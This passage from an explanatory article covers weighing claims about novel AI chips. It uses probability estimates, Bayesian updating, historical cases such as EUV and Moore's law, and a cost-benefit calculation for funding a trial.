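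| 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2033 | 15% | 0.45% | Reserved factory capacity and software that runs common models |

The first chance is high because the design is finished and the factory uses ordinary transistors, but the second is low because every published efficiency figure for AI work comes from a simulation or an estimate. Someone who disagrees can change one number and see how much the result changes.

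New evidence should change these numbers according to how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1:9. Suppose an outside laboratory measures a complete Z1 system and finds a tenfold saving. If such a report is 20 times as likely when the saving is real, the odds rise to 20:9, or 69 per cent. Another encouraging simulation from the company might be only 1.5 times as likely if the saving is real, which would raise the chance from 10 to 14 per cent.

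A similar measurement on a much larger grid would be strong evidence for the Peking University chip. The graphene researchers would first need a device that can drive another like it without a large laboratory laser setup.

### The cost of too much doubt

Someone who rejected every bold hardware claim would have been right about all twelve post-silicon dates, but would also have dismissed EUV lithography shortly before it became essential. In 2006 EUV would have failed most of the six questions, but its machines then improved quickly, so the questions are worth asking again every year or two.

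A large predicted improvement isn't a good reason to reject a claim. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted a 1,300-fold increase in the number of components on a chip within ten years, and he was about right. He had several years of data and an explanation of why costs would fall, and there was no fundamental obstacle.

Unconventional machines can also succeed in a narrow area first. In 2025, UCSB reported that a probabilistic computer had outperformed a leading quantum annealer (a machine that uses quantum effects to search for good solutions) on the same optimisation problems. Anyone who had dismissed probabilistic computing because of Extropic's marketing would have missed this result.

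The evidence needed depends on the decision. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on electricity for AI, and a new chip could cut a tenth of that bill by 90 per cent, saving $90 million a year. If a trial costs $1 million, it is worth running when the chance of success is above about 1.1 per cent, even counting only one year's savings. The 7.5 per cent in the table is high enough to justify a trial, but much too low for the company to design its next data centre around the chip.
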